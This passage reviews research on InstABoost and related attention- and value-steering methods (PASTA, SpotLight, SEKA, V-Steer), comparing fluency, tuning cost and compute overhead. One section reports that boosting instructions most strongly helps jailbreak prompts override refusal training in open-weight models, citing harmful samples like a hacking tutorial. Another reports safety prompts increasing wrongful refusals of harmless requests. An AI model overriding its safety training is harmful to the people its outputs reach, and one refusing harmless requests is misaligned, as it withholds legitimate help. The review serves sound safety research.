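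Some of the printed examples are also mismatched. In the anger example, the question is which country is known as the Land of the Rising Sun, but the unsteered model's answer is about the Taj Mahal and PASTA's is about the largest country in the world. These outputs evidently answer different questions, so readers can't use them to compare the methods.

### Tests by other researchers

No one appears to have independently replicated the 15-task comparison. It covered three models, all from 2024 and with seven or eight billion parameters, so it doesn't show how well the boost works on larger or newer models.

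Zeng and colleagues come closest to testing the problem that the revised version addresses, since their prompts contain directly conflicting instructions. They note that InstABoost improves on plain prompting, but that boosting instructions does not by itself ensure that the model follows the right one. Their method, V-Steer, strengthens the system instruction and weakens the user's conflicting one by rescaling the value vectors of both. On the simple prompts, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.6% to 85.6%.

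They also report that V-Steer outperforms attention steering. The attention steering they describe is similar to InstABoost, but it also reduces attention to the conflicting instruction. In practice, this means it has to locate both instructions, while InstABoost needs only the location of the instruction it boosts.

Attention steering in general does work on newer models. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* reports that PASTA scored 97.16 out of 100 with Qwen3-4B on CounterFact, where the prompt states a fact that contradicts what the model learned in training.

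*Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) applies InstABoost's additive bias to a newer model for a very different purpose. It boosts the attention that Alpamayo-R1, a driving model built on Qwen3-VL, gives to the part of the camera image showing a nearby vehicle. In 50 simulated lane changes, the shift in the planned path grew steadily with the bias, up to an average of about 17 cm.

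In a separate comparison, biasing the first eight layers moved the path by 2.0 cm, and biasing all 36 moved it by 67.6 cm. This is consistent with the design of InstABoost, which acts on every layer. But the experiment involves no instructions, and Prasad and colleagues do not claim that the new paths are better. The average shift was also about 30 times smaller than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

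Their experiment also revealed a problem that anyone replicating InstABoost could run into. The model writes an explanation before it plans a path, and the explanations never changed under the bias. The experimenters logged every attention call and found that the software used a faster attention routine for the explanations, which the bias never reached. Without those logs, they could easily have concluded that the model's reasoning resists steering.

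### A stronger pull towards any instruction

The boost applies to any instruction, good or bad. On all three models, its largest gain over prompting is in harmful compliance, where someone uses the instruction to get round the model's safety training. The competing-rules theory covers this case only loosely, because the tendency to refuse comes from training rather than from a rule in the prompt. The results suggest that a boosted instruction can outweigh both other text and trained behaviour.

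Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version of the paper that InstABoost can break a model's refusals, and point out that latent steering can too. The method requires access to the model's attention calculation, so it is a risk for models whose weights anyone can download. People who can only use a model through a company's interface can't apply InstABoost. For the same reason, well-meaning developers can't boost their own system prompts unless they run the model themselves or the company offers boosting as a feature.

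*The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that InstABoost and similar methods can only strengthen an instruction, and do so whatever the user asks. This may be a problem for a company that boosts its safety instructions, because these methods can't weaken a safety rule when it makes the model refuse a harmless question.

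## What does the boost cost, and do later methods cost less?

InstABoost usually makes text somewhat less fluent, and sometimes the model follows the instruction but neglects the user's question. The method takes little compute to tune, but its published code doesn't work with the fastest ways of computing attention. Several methods from 2026 avoid one or more of these problems, mostly by being more complex than InstABoost.

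### How a judge model rates the text

In *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate fluency from 0 (highly unnatural) through 1 (noticeable errors or awkward phrasing) to 2 (almost perfect). They instructed the judge to ignore completeness, relevance and coherence, so a well-formed sentence can score 2 even if it has nothing to do with the question. In the revised version, the same judge also rates relevance from 0 to 2, based on whether the output tries to answer the user's query.

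Neither score measures correctness. An answer that names the wrong river in good English could get a 2 on both.

The fluency results also depend on the tuning rule, which required an average fluency of 1 but did not reward higher scores. A developer who cares more about fluency could choose a smaller M and accept weaker steering.

### What happens as the boost gets stronger

In the revised version, the experimenters varied each method's strength on two tasks, sadness and open-ended power-seeking. As strength increased, the latent methods' outputs became less fluent and SpotLight's became less relevant. InstABoost's scores declined slowly between M = 3 and M = 19. The earlier version has a similar comparison on AdvBench, where the latent methods' fluency fell sharply and InstABoost's did not.

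These curves don't compare the methods at equal strengths, because 0.5 on one method's scale isn't equivalent to 0.5 on another's. The revised version plots M = 3 as 0.1 and M = 19 as 0.9, on the same axis as the size of a steering vector and SpotLight's target share.

Comparing fluency at similar steering success is fairer, and it doesn't always favour InstABoost. On AdvBench with gemma-7b-it, InstABoost and the latent method Linear had nearly equal success (0.73 and 0.70), but Linear's text was more fluent (1.67 versus 1.37). On Llama-3-8B, InstABoost was more fluent than Linear but less successful, so neither is clearly better there.

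Guardieiro and colleagues suggest that adding a steering vector can push hidden states outside the range the model can handle, and that changing attention is gentler. The arithmetic partly supports this, because a boosted head still outputs a weighted average of value vectors that the model computed itself, however large M is, while a steering vector can be arbitrarily long. But averaging the wrong tokens can still lead to poor text, and the effects of many boosted heads can add up across layers.

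### Fluency on individual tasks

On sadness, Llama-3-8B's fluency in the revised version fell from 1.82 with prompting alone to 1.48 with InstABoost. SpotLight scored 1.04. On anger, InstABoost caused no loss. Many of the larger losses are on other models:

| Model and task | Version | Instruction-only prompting | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | Revised | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| gemma-7b-it, AdvBench | Revised | 1.65 | 1.37 |
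| gemma-7b-it, JailbreakBench | Revised | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| gemma-7b-it, open-ended wealth-seeking | Revised | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| gemma-7b-it, open-ended power-seeking | Revised | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench | Earlier | 1.97 | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, JailbreakBench | Earlier | 1.92 | 1.20 |

The two persona rows suggest that the boost reduces fluency mainly when it changes the model's behaviour. On gemma, it greatly increased wealth-seeking but had no effect on power-seeking, and only the wealth-seeking answers became less fluent.

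The harmful-compliance rows probably exaggerate the damage. Refusals are usually short stock sentences that easily score a 2, so any method that replaces them with longer text is likely to lower the average. Even so, Qwen's scores of about 1.2 are well below the 1.62 to 1.88 it got with boosted emotion instructions.

The instruction itself can also reduce fluency. On AdvBench, Gemma's fluency score was 1.94 without an instruction and 1.65 with one, so adding the instruction reduced fluency about as much as boosting it did.

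### What the scores can miss

In one test, Llama-3-8B was asked for the world's longest river and told to sound sad. With prompting alone, its answer included a sigh, the Nile's name and length, and then a lament for lost beauty. With boosting, the answer called the river "a reminder of all the things that have been lost" and hadn't named it by the point where the printed sample breaks off. The sad answer produced with PASTA named the Nile, but the one produced with SpotLight didn't.

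SpotLight's answer to one power-seeking question copies the instruction's wording: "I seek to stop the politician as if you were seeking power." Such copying is consistent with the loss of context that the competing-rules theory predicts, in which a model attends too much to the instruction and too little to the question.

The harmful-compliance samples suggest that overcoming a refusal doesn't always produce a useful answer. Asked for a hacking tutorial, the boosted model writes one sentence in which the speaker claims to be a malicious actor. Asked for a blog post promoting eating disorders, it writes one sentence in the voice of someone with an eating disorder. Neither output begins with "Sure," as instructed. The samples come without scores, so it is unclear whether Llama Guard counted them as successes.

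These are single examples, so they can't show how common the problem is. The samples are also the same in both versions, even though some of InstABoost's scores changed. The benchmark checks facts only in its two question-answering tasks, where the boosted instruction itself asks for the right answer. It doesn't measure how often a model told to sound sad or frightened still gives correct information.

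### Tuning takes little work

InstABoost has one setting, M. In the earlier version, Guardieiro and colleagues tried ten values of M on 100 validation examples, a total of 1,000 evaluations. Each evaluation requires generating an output and scoring it, partly with a paid judge model. Testing every attention head separately on 100 examples would take 102,400 evaluations for Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and 78,400 for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784.

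This comparison slightly favors InstABoost, because PASTA can reuse one head search across tasks. The revised version does this by keeping a fixed set of heads, whereas InstABoost uses a new M for every task. But tuning InstABoost for 15 tasks at 1,000 evaluations each would take only 15,000, so it still needs far fewer evaluations than PASTA unless a developer tunes it separately for about a hundred tasks.

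### Why editing attention can slow a model down

Ordinary attention code computes a table of weights with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. FlashAttention and similar routines avoid storing this table in the GPU's main memory. They process the keys and values in small blocks and keep only running totals, which saves a lot of memory traffic. InstABoost's published code multiplies the weights after the softmax, so it needs the full table, which these routines don't store.

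Two papers on later methods report the overhead of this kind of editing, though neither tested InstABoost. Zeng and colleagues ran a PASTA-style method on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the time per token rose 2.4-fold, from 10.3 to 24.7 milliseconds, while peak memory rose by only about 1%.

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* reports a much larger increase in memory use. With prompts averaging 4,362 tokens, PASTA increased the time per sample on Qwen3-8B-Base from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds. In batches of ten, it raised peak memory from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes. Prompt length explains much of this increase, because the attention table grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 16-bit precision, the table for one layer and ten such prompts takes about 12 gigabytes, so two copies would account for nearly all of the increase. With short prompts, the table adds very little memory.

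Zeng and colleagues argue that any attention steering has to build the full table, whether it acts before or after the softmax. This is too broad. InstABoost's bias B is the same for every token and head, so a developer can build it into the vectors before the fast routine runs. Add one extra number to each query vector and each key vector:

q′ = (q, 1)

k′ⱼ = (kⱼ, B√d) for instruction tokens, and (kⱼ, 0) for all others

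Keeping the original divisor √d, the new score is

q′ · k′ⱼ / √d = sⱼ + B

for instruction tokens and sⱼ for the rest, which is exactly InstABoost. An ordinary fast routine can then compute attention without storing the table, provided that it accepts the slightly longer vectors. This shows that the slowdown isn't inherent in InstABoost, but doesn't say how fast such code would run in practice. SpotLight can't use the same shortcut directly, because its bias depends on the instruction's actual share, which the code has to measure first for each token and head.

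### SEKA edits the keys

SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification), the method in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, also acts before attention, but it learns what to change. The researchers pair short texts with relevant and irrelevant questions, record the key vectors of the answer's words, and use singular value decomposition to find directions associated with relevance. In simplified form, SEKA replaces the key k of a highlighted token with

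k′ = k + gPk

where P keeps only the part of k along the learned directions, and g sets the strength. This adds g(q · Pk)/√d to the token's attention score. Unlike B, this bias depends on the query and can be negative, so SEKA doesn't guarantee that every highlighted token gets more attention. It acts only in heads whose keys differ enough between relevant and irrelevant questions.

SEKA added 0.03 seconds per sample and 0.03 gigabytes of memory in the test where PASTA added 1.03 seconds and 23 gigabytes. An adaptive variant, AdaSEKA, combines directions learned from four datasets depending on the prompt. It added 0.27 seconds and 15.6 gigabytes.

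SEKA's speed did not reduce its accuracy. On CounterFact with Qwen3-4B, SEKA scored 99.02 and PASTA scored 97.16. With Qwen3-14B, the scores were 98.92 and 76.84. PASTA did better in a few cases, such as identifying people's occupations with Gemma3-12B.

The value of the learned directions varies by model. With Qwen3-4B, random directions in the selected heads raised the CounterFact score from 45.00 to 94.96. With Gemma3-12B, random directions reached only 63.08, compared with 98.86 for the learned directions. Using random directions in all heads cut Qwen3-4B's score on a pronoun-changing task from 90.52 to 36.95.

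SEKA therefore requires some of the preparation that InstABoost avoids: example prompts, learned directions, selected heads and tuned strengths. Its main experiments compare it with PASTA and a method that edits output probabilities, but not with InstABoost. It clearly adds less computational overhead than PASTA, but there is no direct evidence that it makes models follow instructions better than InstABoost does.

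### Changing the strength during generation

InstABoost uses the same M for every generated token, even after the model has adopted the right tone and only needs to state a fact. Guardieiro and colleagues suggested adaptive strength as future work. Directer, which Kang and Kim describe in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, adjusts the strength at each step. It compares the steered and unsteered predictions for the next token and weakens the steering if the steered prediction looks implausible. This could protect fluency, but the comparison takes extra computation.

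SpotLight also adapts its bias. Venkateswaran and Contractor say the method improves instruction following without harming performance, but its relevance and fluency were poor in the InstABoost paper. The settings may partly explain the difference, because Guardieiro and colleagues tried targets up to three times the default and chose the one that steered best. A high target may make the model sound sadder but also make it less likely to answer the question. That would not show that SpotLight has this problem at its default target.

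### V-Steer changes the values

V-Steer, the value-rescaling method from Zeng and colleagues, multiplies the values of the system instruction's tokens by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user instruction by 0.25 by default. Because models store the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, V-Steer needs to edit the values only once, after the model has read the prompt. Generation with V-Steer took 10.4 milliseconds per token, almost the same as without steering.

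The effect is closely related to InstABoost's. Suppose a head gives the instruction 10% of its attention. If V-Steer multiplies the instruction's values by 3.5, the instruction's contribution becomes 3.5 times as large and the others don't change. InstABoost with M = 3.5 makes the instruction's contribution 2.8 times as large and reduces the others by a fifth, because it renormalises the weights. The two outputs point in the same direction, but V-Steer's is 1.25 times as long. V-Steer therefore doesn't suppress the rest of the prompt unless it is set to, but its output is no longer a weighted average.

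V-Steer uses one pass over the prompt to estimate how much each instruction contributes, through each head, to the model's first predicted token. It then edits only the heads where the user's instruction contributes more. Editing all heads worked slightly better but increased the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. Zeng and colleagues contrast V-Steer's head selection with InstABoost's use of every head. Their warning about using every head is reasonable, but collapse was still rare, and they measured it while editing values, not attention.

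A simpler version, V-Simple, treats the whole system message and the whole user message as the two conflicting parts. Its results on Llama-3.1-8B show how much a boost can do alone, and what it costs on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Setting | System instruction followed | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.8% | 66.1 |
| Boost system message only | 42.5% | 64.2 |
| Also reduce user message by 25% | 60.6% | 64.2 |
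| Also reduce user message by 75% | 82.9% | 57.6 |

Boosting alone achieved about half of the total gain. The rest came from weakening the user's message, and the strongest setting lowered the score by 8.5 points on MMLU, where the user's message contains the question. Weakening the message moderately looks like a better compromise. V-Steer can also lower scores when the instructions agree. Across nine such tasks, the average score fell by 2.0 points, but scores on two safety tasks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

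Zeng and colleagues tested an attention-steering baseline that followed the system instruction 58% to 79% of the time, less often than V-Steer in every setting. They did not test InstABoost's plain boost under its own name, so the size of V-Steer's advantage over it is unknown.

### Strengthening a safety rule only when it applies

*The Safety Operator* offers an alternative to boosting a safety instruction on every request. It tests Gemma 3 1B with and without a one-sentence instruction to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. The instruction reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 26.5% to 13.8%, but increased wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 11.6% to 19.6%. Boosting the instruction might strengthen both effects, though the experiment doesn't test this.

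Their method changes the instruction instead of the attention calculation. They run the model with and without the instruction and compare the vectors entering a feedforward layer, the part of a layer that follows attention. If the vector is A without the instruction and A′ with it, the strength of the effect is

λ = (A′ · A) / (A · A)

A λ of 1 is meant to indicate no effect. The researchers optimise the instruction, or a suffix added to it, to increase λ on harmful requests and keep it near 1 on harmless ones. A weight ρ sets how much the second goal counts. The developer then puts the new instruction in the prompt, so generation needs no special attention code.

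At suitable values of ρ, the optimised instructions reduced both successful attacks and wrongful refusals on held-out test requests. But λ can miss large changes in A, because it stays at exactly 1 when an instruction changes A only at right angles to its original direction. The researchers report that A and A′ stay closely aligned in practice, which makes this less of a problem. The method also needs a set of harmful and harmless requests and an optimisation run, and some of the instructions it produces are lists of numbers that can't be written as words. The researchers leave comparisons with other steering methods, including InstABoost, to future work.
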